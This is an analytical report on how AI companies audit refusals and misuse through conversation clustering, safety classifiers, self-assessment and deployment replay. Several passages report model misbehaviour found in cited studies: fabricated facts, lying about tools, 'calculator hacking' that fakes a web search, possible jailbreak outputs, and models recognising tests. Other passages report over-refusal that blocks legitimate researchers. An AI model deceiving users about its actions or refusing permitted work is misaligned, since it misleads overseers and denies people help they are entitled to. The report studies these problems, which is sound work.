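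A case from September 2024 shows why these differences matter. Clio grouped requests for search-engine keywords on a single topic, sent from many accounts. No single conversation broke the rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were an automated network producing spam, and Anthropic removed them. An aggregation threshold might have discarded a small network like this one. Without links to accounts, Anthropic could have seen the pattern but not acted on it.

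Account records could also help with gray-zone requests. If someone asks about the same web server flaw in twenty conversations and names a different company's server each time, the pattern is more suspicious than any single question. A research run would hide that pattern, but the classifier comparison needs only totals for each cluster, so in principle Anthropic could run it with the stronger privacy rules.

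Designated Trust and Safety staff may read flagged conversations in a secure environment. Clio's "traces" feature opens representative examples from a cluster. Staff may use it on sensitive data only with an authorized business need.

Classifier errors therefore threaten users' privacy as well as their access to help. If a classifier flags a résumé because it contains a name, address and work history, human reviewers may then read it.

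Anthropic states several safeguards for this work:

- It does not take automatic action against accounts on the basis of Clio's clusters alone. Its 2024 article adds the words "at this time".
- Clio does not support analysis by location.
- Safety runs exclude some accounts, including trusted organizations with zero-retention agreements, under which Anthropic does not keep their data.

The rule against automatic action matters because a cluster can include innocent people. Before the 2024 US election, for instance, Trust and Safety staff examined clusters of political conversations, many of them harmless, such as explanations of the political system. When a cluster looked suspicious, staff often ran Clio again and sometimes read a limited number of conversations before deciding whether to remove an account.

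Excluding zero-retention customers protects their privacy but leaves their conversations out of the audit. Anthropic is now trying to narrow this gap. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, reports that Enterprise Frontier Safeguards entered public beta in November. The system helps these customers detect misuse spread over many requests while the conversations stay in their own cloud storage.

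### Later studies of flags, refusals and pushback

Anthropic later found another case where reviewing conversations together exposed false positives. It worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration to build a classifier that detects conversations about developing nuclear weapons. Anthropic reports that the classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts in a test on artificial examples and flagged none of the harmless ones. But in real use, it flagged conversations about news from the Middle East. A second system, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless.

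The test found no false positives, but it may have included only about 100 harmless prompts. It used "hundreds" of prompts, and the overall accuracy of 96.2% implies that nearly three-quarters of them were concerning. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3% of harmless prompts would still have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes on 100 of them. Reviewing conversations together could also make a real request for weapons help look harmless among dozens of questions about the news.

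Two studies from 2025 used Clio's methods to examine how Claude responds to users. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) started with 700,000 Claude.ai conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 that called for subjective judgment. Claude then classified the assistant's responses to the values users expressed, from strong support to strong resistance. Strong resistance, which included refusals, occurred in 3.0% of these conversations. It was most common when users sought harmful, explicit or unethical content, such as hacking techniques.

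That pattern is what one would hope to see, but the 3.0% includes conversations in which Claude argued for opposing values without refusing anything, so it is not a refusal rate. The study also removed conversations whose answers depended mainly on facts, which probably excluded many technical questions about security. Huang and colleagues did not assess whether each refusal was justified. They also warn that a Claude model may be biased when it judges Claude's behavior, for example by finding helpfulness too readily.

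The study did produce leads on wrongful compliance. A few responses expressed values such as "dominance" and "amorality", most of which appeared in about 0.01% of conversations, or roughly 30 in this sample. Huang and colleagues passed these on to Anthropic's safety teams as possible jailbreaks, in which a user tricks the model into ignoring its rules. Looking for strange features in responses can reveal some rare failures that a map of topics would hide.

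Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) examined 131,484 emotional or personal conversations, selected from about 4.5 million. Claude pushed back in fewer than 10% of the conversations involving companionship, counseling, coaching or relationship advice. Common reasons included requests for dangerous weight-loss advice, statements about suicide or self-harm, and requests for a medical diagnosis.

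The definition of pushback was also broad, and included both refusing a request and challenging a user's harsh remarks about themselves. A high rate might therefore reflect unnecessary refusals or good care, and Anthropic notes that a low rate could be a problem if users get used to unconditional support. An audit of mistaken refusals would need to count refusals separately and then judge whether each kind was appropriate.

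A newer system does record refusals separately. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic asks Claude to assess a conversation immediately after each response. Claude reports whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, how urgently a person should review it, and whether Claude refused. It also gives a one-sentence explanation, which the 2024 concern score lacked.

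With Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. According to Zhang and colleagues, self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed and has helped improve Anthropic's other classifiers. But the 78% measures agreement with another classifier, which is itself a model, so it may differ from true recall.

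An auditor could search these records for harmful requests that Claude did not refuse, which might be wrongful compliance, and for harmless requests that it refused, which might be over-refusals. The search for over-refusals is likely to miss many cases. If Claude refuses the administrator because it mistakes her question for an attack, it will probably repeat the mistake and report that the request was harmful.

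Comparing nearly identical requests avoids some of this circularity. *RAW* (2026) matches similar prompts in real chat logs to study what users do after a refusal. In one pair, the same user sent the same yes-or-no question twice in one month. The model refused once and answered once, and the user abandoned the conversation where it refused but continued the one where it answered. An auditor can see without a harm score that these decisions were inconsistent, but can't tell from the pair alone which was right.

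Auditors also lose evidence when users leave after a refusal. *RAW* estimates that, in a set of 36,410 GPT-4 Turbo conversations with a high proportion of risky requests, a refusal reduced the chance that the user sent another message by about 13 percentage points. If the administrator leaves after a refusal, she never explains that the server is hers, so the auditor has only her first question to judge.

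## Constitutional Classifiers: counting refusals on live traffic

Clio's audits depend on a model's judgment of each conversation. A simpler method is to count how often a safeguard stops people, which software can do without summarizing a chat or showing it to anyone. Anthropic has published such counts for its Constitutional Classifiers, which block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

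*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reported that an early version added 0.38 percentage points to the share of conversations refused. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported that a newer version flagged 0.05% of queries. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the change from 0.38 to 0.05 as an 87% drop. But the two papers measured different things, and a closer comparison gives a drop of a little under a third.

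### What the classifiers do

The researchers start with a list of permitted and restricted content, which they call a constitution. It is a different document from the one that sets out Claude's values. The chemical weapons version, for example, lists explaining high-school chemistry as permitted and purifying restricted chemicals as restricted. A language model writes example conversations of both kinds, and the researchers train the classifiers on them.

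In the 2025 system, one classifier checked the user's message and another scored Claude's answer as Claude wrote it, so it could stop an answer partway through. Each classifier blocked when its score passed a threshold. A lower threshold stops more attacks but also more harmless requests, so the refusal rate is partly the developer's choice. Sharma and colleagues picked the thresholds that caught the most attacks while keeping false positives within limits on public datasets. For WildChat conversations with several turns, the limit was an increase of 0.5 percentage points. The result of 0.38 points on Anthropic's own traffic is therefore about what they aimed for.

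Sharma and colleagues' first prototype used much stricter settings and refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. Outside testers attacked this prototype for an estimated 3,000 hours or more without finding a method that worked on all ten forbidden questions. An improved version for the same range of weapons had a false-positive rate of about 1.74% on Claude.ai traffic. The version with the 0.38-point increase covered only chemical weapons, and they tested it with automated attacks, so the prototype's results against human testers don't apply to it.

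### Nineteen conversations out of 5,000

The 0.38-percentage-point increase equals 19 additional refusals in a random sample of 5,000 conversations on Claude.ai Free and Pro. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's article for the public, reports that the increase was not statistically significant.

Whether that conclusion is right depends on whether the researchers paired the comparison by examining the same conversations with and without the classifiers. The paper describes one sample for both conditions, but it doesn't mention a paired test, and it gives each refusal rate a separate error bar, as if the two rates came from unrelated groups of conversations.

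Suppose Claude alone refused 100 of the 5,000 conversations, and Claude with the classifiers refused 119. The classifiers can only add refusals, so if Claude's answers were the same in both conditions, the 19 extra refusals are conversations that the classifiers blocked and Claude did not refuse. The classifiers therefore had an effect, and only its size on all traffic is uncertain. At the 95% confidence level, 19 blocks in 5,000 conversations are consistent with a true rate between about 0.23% and 0.59%. A test that treated the two conditions as unrelated samples would find no significant difference between the refusal rates of 2.0% and 2.4%, since each has a margin of error of about 0.4 points.

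If the researchers generated new answers for the second condition, some of the difference could be chance variation in Claude's refusals. Even so, "not statistically significant" would mean only that the sample was too small to rule out zero increase in refusals. It would not be evidence that the classifiers had no effect on ordinary users.

The sample also does not show how many of the 19 blocks were mistakes, because Sharma and colleagues drew the conversations at random and do not report having people check the blocked ones. They treat the increase as a false-positive rate, which is probably close to the truth, since requests for chemical weapons are rare.

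### The December 2025 shadow deployment

The newer system has two stages. In the first, a small classifier called a probe checks every exchange using the model's internal activity, which takes little compute. Suspicious exchanges go to a larger classifier that reads both the user's message and the answer. The system then combines the two scores to decide whether to flag the exchange.

Cunningham and colleagues tested the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. They ran it in what they call a shadow deployment, in which a system records its verdicts but does not block anything. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic for further checking, and the full system flagged 0.05%. The full system therefore flagged fewer than one in 100 of the exchanges that the probe sent on.

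A shadow deployment does not change what users do, which is an advantage over counting actual blocks. A person whose question is blocked may send it again five times, adding five refusals to the count, or may leave. However, a shadow deployment cannot measure how a block affects the user.

The paper is inconsistent about which kind of test this was. Its main text describes a month-long shadow deployment but defines the flag rate as "the proportion of queries refused". An appendix says the refusal rates come from the first week after each system's deployment. The distinction matters little for the size of the rate, but the inconsistency leaves it unclear whether real users were turned away.

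### Why 0.38% and 0.05% are hard to compare

Cunningham and colleagues call the earlier result "a refusal rate of 0.38%", but Sharma and colleagues had reported 0.38% as an increase in the refusal rate. The total refusal rate in 2025 was higher because it also included requests that Claude itself declined. The 0.05% covers only the classifiers' flags, some of which may be on requests that Claude would have refused anyway.

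The units also differ: the 2025 rate was measured on a sample of conversations, while the 2026 rate is a share of queries. If the average conversation had ten queries and every flag fell in a different conversation, 0.05% of queries would be 0.5% of conversations, which is higher than the 2025 figure. Flags probably cluster in a few conversations, which would make the true share lower, but the published numbers are not enough to calculate it.

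The better comparison is in the 2026 paper. Cunningham and colleagues built their own version of the 2025 design, covering all four kinds of weapons, and reported refusal rates on production traffic for it and three newer systems.

| System | Share of production queries refused |
|---|---:|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both sides of the exchange | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version without a probe | 0.036% |
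| Final version with a probe | 0.050% |

The refusal rate fell by 32% from the rebuilt 2025 design to the final version, but the final version refused more than the two systems before it. It was much cheaper to run and did better against human attackers, which may well justify the higher rate. The comparison is imperfect because the systems did not all guard the same model, and each one's first week had different traffic.

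Thresholds explain some of the gap between 0.38% and 0.073%. For the rebuilt 2025 design, the researchers set the thresholds to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, a tighter limit than Sharma and colleagues used. The design refused a smaller share of Anthropic's traffic, so in this case the WildChat rate was higher than the rate a developer should expect.

Anthropic's summary describes the 0.05% as the refusal rate "on harmless queries", but the paper reports the share of all queries flagged, without separating harmless from harmful ones. Some of the flagged queries may have been real attempts to get help with weapons. If so, the summary slightly overstates the number of mistakes.

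### What the rate limits and what it leaves open

If a system blocks 0.05% of traffic, it wrongly blocks at most 0.05%, or 500 exchanges in a million. Auditors can establish this limit without judging which blocks were correct.

The guarantee applies only to traffic on which the classifiers run. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that for months this did not include contractors' chats. The guarantee also does not cover dangerous requests that the classifiers miss. A classifier that never flagged anything would have a refusal rate of zero and would miss all of them. To look for misses, Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack the final system, who found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. This is good evidence that the system resists skilled attack, but it does not estimate recall on ordinary traffic,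 where the requests are different.

The most important limitation for gray-zone requests is that an average over all traffic can hide a high rate of wrongful blocks in a small group. Most people who use Claude never ask about pathogens or toxic chemicals, so a weapons classifier is unlikely to block them. Wrongful blocks will tend to fall on people whose legitimate work resembles the restricted content.

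Consider one million exchanges, of which 0.2%, or 2,000, are legitimate questions about advanced biology. The system blocks 500 exchanges in all, and half of those blocks, equal to 0.025% of traffic, wrongly fall on these questions. The share of legitimate advanced biology questions that the system blocks is then

0.025% ÷ 0.2% = 12.5%

or 250 out of 2,000. A biologist who asked 20 such questions, each with an independent 12.5% chance of a block, would have a 93% chance of running into at least one. The overall rate would still be 0.05%.

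More generally, if a system blocks a share *b* of all traffic and a group's legitimate requests make up a share *g*, the system could be blocking up to *b* ÷ *g* of those requests. With *b* at 0.05%, the maximum is 0.5% for a group with a tenth of all traffic and 25% for the biologists in the example. For any group with 0.05% of traffic or less, the maximum is 100%, so the system could block all of the group's legitimate requests without exceeding the overall rate. Toxicologists or vaccine researchers could easily be that small a share of a general chatbot's users.

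### Evidence that false positives are concentrated

Sharma and colleagues' own tests suggest the concentration is real. They used Claude to find chemistry conversations in WildChat and sampled 1,000 of them. Claude refused 3.6% on its own, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, nearly doubling the refusals. That increase of 3.4 percentage points was about nine times the increase on general Claude.ai traffic. The comparison with and without classifiers was clearly paired, because the researchers ran the classifiers on answers Claude had already given. Because they selected conversations about chemistry, a few of the blocks may have been correct.

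The false-positive rate was higher on harder questions. It was 1.50% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, and 26.05% on those from GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions. Sharma and colleagues think the classifiers were not capable enough in advanced chemistry to tell it apart from weapons work, and they found that larger classifiers generally made fewer such mistakes. The difference is large enough to matter, even though real chemists may rarely ask questions in exam form.

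The researchers also trained the classifiers to block attempts to set up coded communication with the model, whatever the message was about. Some of the 19 blocked conversations could therefore have been about harmless puzzles or homework on ciphers rather than chemistry.

The newer system may have a similar problem. Cunningham and colleagues mention that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers they compared it with did. In the final system, the probe's score counts for 55% of the decision on exchanges that reach the second stage. But they report no separate refusal rate for scientists, so the effect on them could be large or negligible.

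### Fable 5 and the biology safeguards

The concentration was much easier to see with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic blocked them because it judged that the model could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon. At launch, Anthropic said the model's safeguards, which also cover subjects such as cybersecurity, triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

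Outside testers' results varied widely by subject. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a June article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 handed about 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions, to a weaker model. Another tester, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions. A biologist who read only the 5% figure would have been badly misled about how often the model would help.

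On August 7, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a narrower classifier. The company had rewritten the rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, and retrained the classifier. Anthropic reported that, in its testing, the change reduced biology-related fallbacks, in which a weaker model answers instead, by about 85% across its products. Fable 5 would now help users with lab results, symptoms and biology lessons. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design would still go to Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic said that Fable 5 was therefore not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

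An 85% reduction in biology fallbacks is substantial, but we can't convert it into a share of traffic without the starting rate. It could mean a drop from 2% of sessions to 0.3%, or from 0.2% to 0.03%. Anthropic also says it checked that the new classifier would "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but it doesn't say how often the classifier missed such content. The announcement is therefore better evidence that everyday users benefited than that the safeguard remained as strong as before.

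The reduction could also leave researchers no better off. If the old classifier had produced 1,000 biology fallbacks, 900 on everyday questions and 100 on professional research, an 85% cut would leave 150. If all 100 research questions still triggered the classifier, everyday fallbacks would drop from 900 to 50, and research would rise from a tenth of the total to two-thirds.

Anthropic described the change similarly in September, when *Made with Fable 5.1* said that the safeguards "fire 85% less often for benign requests related to elementary biology and medical questions". This claim is narrower than the August one, which covered biology-related fallbacks in general. The same announcement says that queries about life sciences research and development still go to the Opus models.

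### When a blocked researcher is not a false positive

Anthropic defines a false positive as a block on content that the classifier was not meant to cover. The company deliberately included dual-use biology research in the classifier's scope, so blocking a vaccine researcher's virology question counts as correct, even though a perfectly informed system would have answered it. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Their questions might have looked much like those of someone who wanted the toxin.

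A classifier can therefore have a very low false-positive rate and still block nearly every professional in a field. This may explain why Anthropic lists biology among the categories with its lowest false-positive rates but advises against using Fable models for professional biology research. The current version of that help page also gives this advice for Fable 5.2, the newest public model.

The cybersecurity figures raise the same issue. Anthropic says that the safeguards on Fable 5.1 produce 60% fewer false positives than before, and that users of Claude Code, its programming tool, can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. These are different measures, since interventions include correct blocks. Part of the improvement also came from a rule change that lets Fable 5.1 search for software vulnerabilities. The administrator from the earlier examples could ask it to look for flaws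 in her server's code, but a request to write an exploit or carry out a penetration test (an authorized practice attack) would still go to an Opus model.

Whether a blocked request counts as an error depends on how Anthropic categorizes it. Anthropic's description of the Fable 5 cybersecurity classifiers lists installing patches and analyzing logs as benign, so a block there is probably a false positive. Scanning publicly accessible systems is "low-risk dual use", and the classifiers still block "a large fraction" of these requests as a safety margin. Blocks on exploit development are intentional. An auditor could get three very different false-positive rates from the same traffic, depending on which of these categories count as errors.

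Neither 60% figure comes with a starting rate. The Fable 5.1 system card, Anthropic's report on its safety tests, says only that the model's cybersecurity classifiers produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch but are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. Anthropic's help page tells users to expect "high fallback rates" for cybersecurity work.

Fallbacks also make the counting harder. After a fallback in the Claude apps, the conversation stays on the Opus model until the user switches back, so one block could lead to a dozen answers from a weaker model. When the user does switch back, the original message may trigger the classifier again, so a user who keeps switching could add several blocks for one question. Anthropic would need to publish the share of users affected, as well as the share of queries or sessions, to show how common the problem is.

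OpenAI has acknowledged a similar burden on scientists. Its help page *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, about less restricted access for vetted institutions, says that the company's standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers" doing beneficial work, but it doesn't give a rate.

### Measuring the burden on legitimate researchers

Separate refusal rates for fields such as virology, toxicology and network security would be the most useful addition to an overall rate. A system like Clio could produce them, but they would not show which blocked users had legitimate purposes, and sometimes even a detailed investigation cannot establish that. Anthropic said in September that it had disrupted several cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could aid biological weapons development. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Possible Efforts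 to Build Biological Weapons* (2026), the company could not determine whether the research was legitimate.

Verified users offer a partial solution. Anthropic has begun enrolling scientists in its *Life Sciences Verification Program*, which gives them looser safeguards for professional research. With their agreement, it could run the public classifiers on their traffic as a shadow deployment and count how often the classifiers would have blocked them. Because the company has checked who these people are, most of those blocks would be over-refusals in the ordinary sense, whatever the classifiers' official scope. But the first participants belong to a small set of vetted US organizations, so the result might not hold for students, independent researchers or scientists in other countries.

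## Deployment Simulation: replaying ChatGPT conversations with a new model

A refusal rate on live traffic can change because the model has changed or because users are asking for different things. Replaying the same conversations with another model separates these two causes. OpenAI published a method for doing this, Deployment Simulation, in June 2026. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, used it to forecast how often new ChatGPT models would misbehave. The paper did not measure mistaken refusals, but the method could be used to measure them.

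### The five steps

1. Software picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to the chosen message and deletes everything after it.
2. The new model, known as the candidate, writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehavior that the researchers were not already tracking.
4. The researchers add any new kinds to their list, fix the grading instructions for each kind, and have a model count how often it occurs. The resulting rate is the forecast.
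5. After release, they run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

Suppose the system administrator pasted the notice about her web server, read the old model's explanation of the flaw, and then asked what traces an attack would leave in the logs. If the software picked her second message, the candidate would receive the conversation up to and including that message, with the old model's explanation intact. It would write only the answer about logs, and the graders would judge only that answer.

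The forecasts are rates per reply, so long conversations count for more than short ones, as in some Clio runs.

### Whose conversations OpenAI used

The study's 1.3 million conversations date from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All came from users who allow this use of their data. Williams and colleagues report only totals and statistical comparisons.

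The sample excludes Enterprise accounts, the API (through which programmers build on OpenAI's models), the coding agent Codex, OpenAI's own employees, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. Like Clio's published results, it therefore probably underrepresents security professionals. It would also omit a conversation in which an administrator uploaded a log file, or one she held in a temporary chat because her question was sensitive.

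OpenAI's removal of personal details can distort the replay. In its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI says it suspects that this step caused false positives for "fabricated facts", possibly to different degrees for the two models it compared. The removal could also distort refusal results, because a candidate model might refuse a request without the administrator's job title that it would otherwise have answered.

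### How accurate the forecasts were

The main test covered 20 categories of misbehavior by GPT-5.4. Eleven involved harmful content or unhealthy interactions with users, and nine involved misalignment, mostly deception such as inventing search results. Williams and colleagues filed their first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. They revised them on April 20, after the release, once they had improved the simulation. Nobody on the team looked at the production measurements until April 21, so they made the revised forecasts without seeing the outcome.

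The researchers compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. One used "Challenging Prompts", a set of real prompts that had led models to misbehave. The other used the previous model's rates unchanged.

When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for the hard prompts. These cases come from three releases, and all concern disallowed content. Three of the hard prompts' six misses were on extremism, where no model gave a bad reply to the prompts, so they predicted no change. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the hard prompts in 7 of 10. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the hard prompts in 16 of 27.

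Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 pairs from three releases. A forecast that repeated the previous release's rates would probably also correlate well, because some kinds of misbehavior are always far more common than others. For example, GPT-5.4's actual rates ranged from 2.2 per 100,000 replies for remarks about being tested to 322.3 for fabricated facts.

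For GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming no change. The researchers scored each forecast rate *p* against *K* cases in *N* real replies with

−[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)] ÷ *N*

A lower score means the observed count was less surprising given the forecast. The simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average was slightly worse. The effects of two common categories on that average nearly canceled out. Lying about tools rose from 65.0 to 206.8 per 100,000 replies, close to the simulation's forecast of 198.2. Fabricated facts rose from 267.7 to 322.3, but the simulation forecast a fall to 127.2.

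The simulation came closer to the actual rate than the no-change forecast did in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. However, a developer learns which rates have changed only after release, and a no-change forecast is bound to do badly on those. The simulation looks most useful for warning of large changes. A replay would probably show a tripling of refusals, but a forecast 20% rise could easily be an error in the simulation.

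### The 21-fold miss

The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. It first appeared with GPT-5.1 and was the only new kind of misalignment the researchers knew of in ChatGPT during the period. Their automated audit, run on a simulation of that release, would have found it in advance.

The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so the simulation forecast a steep fall, but the rate tripled.

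Williams and colleagues looked for the cause by splitting each forecast error into two parts. Let *A* be the forecast, from GPT-5.4 replaying GPT-5.2's conversations. Let *B* be the rate when GPT-5.4 replays its own conversations, and *C* its actual rate after release. Then

*A* ÷ *C* = (*A* ÷ *B*) × (*B* ÷ *C*)

Only the conversations differ between *A* and *B*, so the first ratio measures the effect of changes in what users wrote. The model and the conversations are the same in *B* and *C*, so the second ratio measures how far the simulated environment departs from the real one. The two errors can cancel, so a forecast can look perfect even though one error doubles it and the other halves it.

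Most of the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was generating replies with different software from ChatGPT's, which they have since fixed. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that replaying GPT-5.5's own conversations gave a median error of a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misalignment. But OpenAI had changed the simulation so much that it couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, so the fifth step failed for that release.

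A refusal written as ordinary text should be easier to simulate than a web search. Security work by AI agents is harder to simulate, because the agent's next step depends on what its tools return, and an unreleased model with access to live systems could do serious damage. OpenAI therefore has another model imitate the tools, using a copy of the code and a record of the original session. Williams and colleagues tested this on OpenAI employees' coding sessions by asking a model to tell the real session from the simulated one. It picked the wrong session 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the imitating model didn't have the code and the record, the error rate was only 11.6%.

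### Putting the same request to two models

In a hypothetical month, users ask 1,000 questions about web server flaws. Of these, 200 are requests for attack code and 800 are requests for an explanation. The old model refuses 90% of the code requests and 5% of the explanation requests. The new model still refuses 90% of the code requests, but it refuses 10% of the explanation requests. Just after its release, news of a serious flaw brings in more administrators, so only 100 of the next 1,000 questions are requests for code.

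| | Code requests refused | Explanation requests refused | Overall refusal rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Old model, old requests | 180 of 200 | 40 of 800 | 22% |
| New model, live requests | 90 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 18% |
| New model, old requests replayed | 180 of 200 | 80 of 800 | 26% |

The replay shows that the new model is stricter than the old one, even though the refusal rate on live traffic falls from 22% to 18%.

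Shifts over time were a problem in OpenAI's data. Williams and colleagues found that a typical misbehavior rate varied more while a single model was in use than between one model and the next. Some of that variation may have come from OpenAI's changes to the models' instructions and settings rather than from users.

An auditor should replay the old model too, because a flaw in the simulation will often affect both models similarly. OpenAI did this for GPT-5.6 Sol, running it and GPT-5.5 on past GPT-5.5 conversations. It forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and that disallowed mental health responses would fall by roughly 40%, from 0.03% to 0.02%. It found no other significant changes in disallowed content. However, it used a lenient 10% significance threshold and didn't adjust for testing many categories, so about one in ten unchanged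 categories would be expected to show a significant change by chance.

Comparing the two models' decisions on each request would reveal more than comparing their overall refusal rates. Suppose each model refuses 2,000 of 100,000 replayed requests, but the new one answers 600 that the old one refused and refuses 600 that the old one answered. The refusal rate is the same, but 1,200 decisions have changed. An auditor could group those requests by topic, as Clio does, or ask people to read a sample of them. Some of the changes would be random, since a model can answer a request once and refuse it the next time. Replaying the requests twice with the old model would show how many decisions change by chance.

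OpenAI has done something similar with its employees' coding sessions. It replayed each one with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, then grouped the flagged replies by the user's situation and what the model did wrong. According to OpenAI, these groups covered 86.4% of the flags after human review. The groups helped OpenAI trace GPT-5.5's slightly higher misalignment to specific behaviors, such as acting when the user had only asked a question.

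As with the matched prompts in *RAW*, a changed decision does not show which of the two was right.

### No category for over-refusal

None of the 20 categories covers over-refusal. The closest is "confirmation hacking", in which the model asks for needless confirmation or clarification instead of doing the task. The categories cover wrongful compliance better, because those for violent and non-violent wrongdoing include replies that comply with requests about illegal or violent conduct.

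A model that refused every request would therefore get a perfect score for disallowed content. The rate for non-violent wrongdoing fell from 31.0 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5 to 11.4 with GPT-5.4. The newer model may be better at recognizing criminal requests, or it may refuse more requests that resemble one, including the administrator's question. The published rates are consistent with both explanations.

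According to OpenAI, the technique could measure any property of a deployed model. The company could write a grader for over-refusal and run it on replies it has already generated. Deciding which requests deserved an answer would be difficult, and OpenAI's graders have made mistakes of this kind. When GPT-5.5 scored worse than its predecessor on a hate-speech test, OpenAI traced the lower score to requests to translate hateful text, which its rules allow. A replay might not expose such a mistake because the fifth step uses the same grader, so the forecast could match the production measurement exactly while both were wrong.

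OpenAI tests for over-refusal in other ways. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and is less likely to refuse harmless ones. This result comes from the section on challenging prompts, and OpenAI says the error rates there do not represent average traffic.

Difficult tests and real use can produce different results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update on the model, reports that 90.1% of the new model's replies were acceptable in a self-harm test with simulated users, down from 96.7% for the model it replaced. But OpenAI saw no increase in bad replies when it tried the new model online.

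Models can also recognize tests of over-refusal. Williams and colleagues included one for AI agents in their comparison. GPT-5.2 labeled all of the test's 318 transcripts as tests, compared with only 5.1% of replayed ChatGPT conversations.

The replay would also need to include safety classifiers to cover everything that users experience, but the GPT-5.5 forecasts covered only the model. Leaving classifiers out would matter more for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose cybersecurity safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. OpenAI acknowledges that these safeguards can hinder benign users.

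### One reply at a time

Williams and colleagues found in early experiments that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates. But those experiments were about misbehavior, and later turns may matter more for refusals. If the candidate model refuses to answer the administrator's first question, the replay ends before she can explain that the server is hers. A model that refuses at first and then helps would therefore look the same as one that never helps.

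Replaying later messages has a different problem, because the conversation already contains the old model's replies. If the old model explained the flaw, the candidate may keep helping, even if it would have refused the first question. If the old model refused and the user left, there is no later message to replay.

### How rare a mistake can be

OpenAI says its experiments could not measure behavior that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. For new kinds of misbehavior, the limit was about one in 35,000. At that rate, a sample of 700,000 would contain about 20 cases. The researchers assumed their audit would detect any new kind of misbehavior with at least ten cases in the sample. The main evidence for that assumption is calculator hacking, which was fairly common. A failure that happens once in ten million replies would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one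 million. Replay, like Clio, is therefore unsuited to finding a single dangerous answer.

Over-refusals are probably more common overall, but they may be concentrated in subjects that rarely come up. If one message in 10,000 concerned web server flaws, a random sample of 200,000 would contain about 20 such messages. If the candidate refused six, its true refusal rate could plausibly be from 12% to 54%. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily where misbehavior is likely and correcting for the imbalance. An auditor could do the same for a gray-zone subject by selecting several thousand relevant messages, enough to measure a change of a few percentage points in the refusal rate.

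### WildChat as a substitute for outside auditors

Outside auditors have no access to ChatGPT's private records, so the researchers repeated the simulation with WildChat, the public dataset Shao and colleagues used to try out their questions. They took 100,000 random conversations, had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new last reply, and compared the results with the models' actual rates in ChatGPT.

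*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) used WildChat, a public dataset of conversations, to estimate how often problems occur with five OpenAI models. The estimates had a correlation of 0.65 with the actual rates. They were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when the researchers replayed recent ChatGPT conversations, and about 95% were within a factor of 11. The WildChat estimates correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. An auditor could use WildChat to tell a common problem from a very rare one, but not to decide whether a new model is 20% worse than the last.

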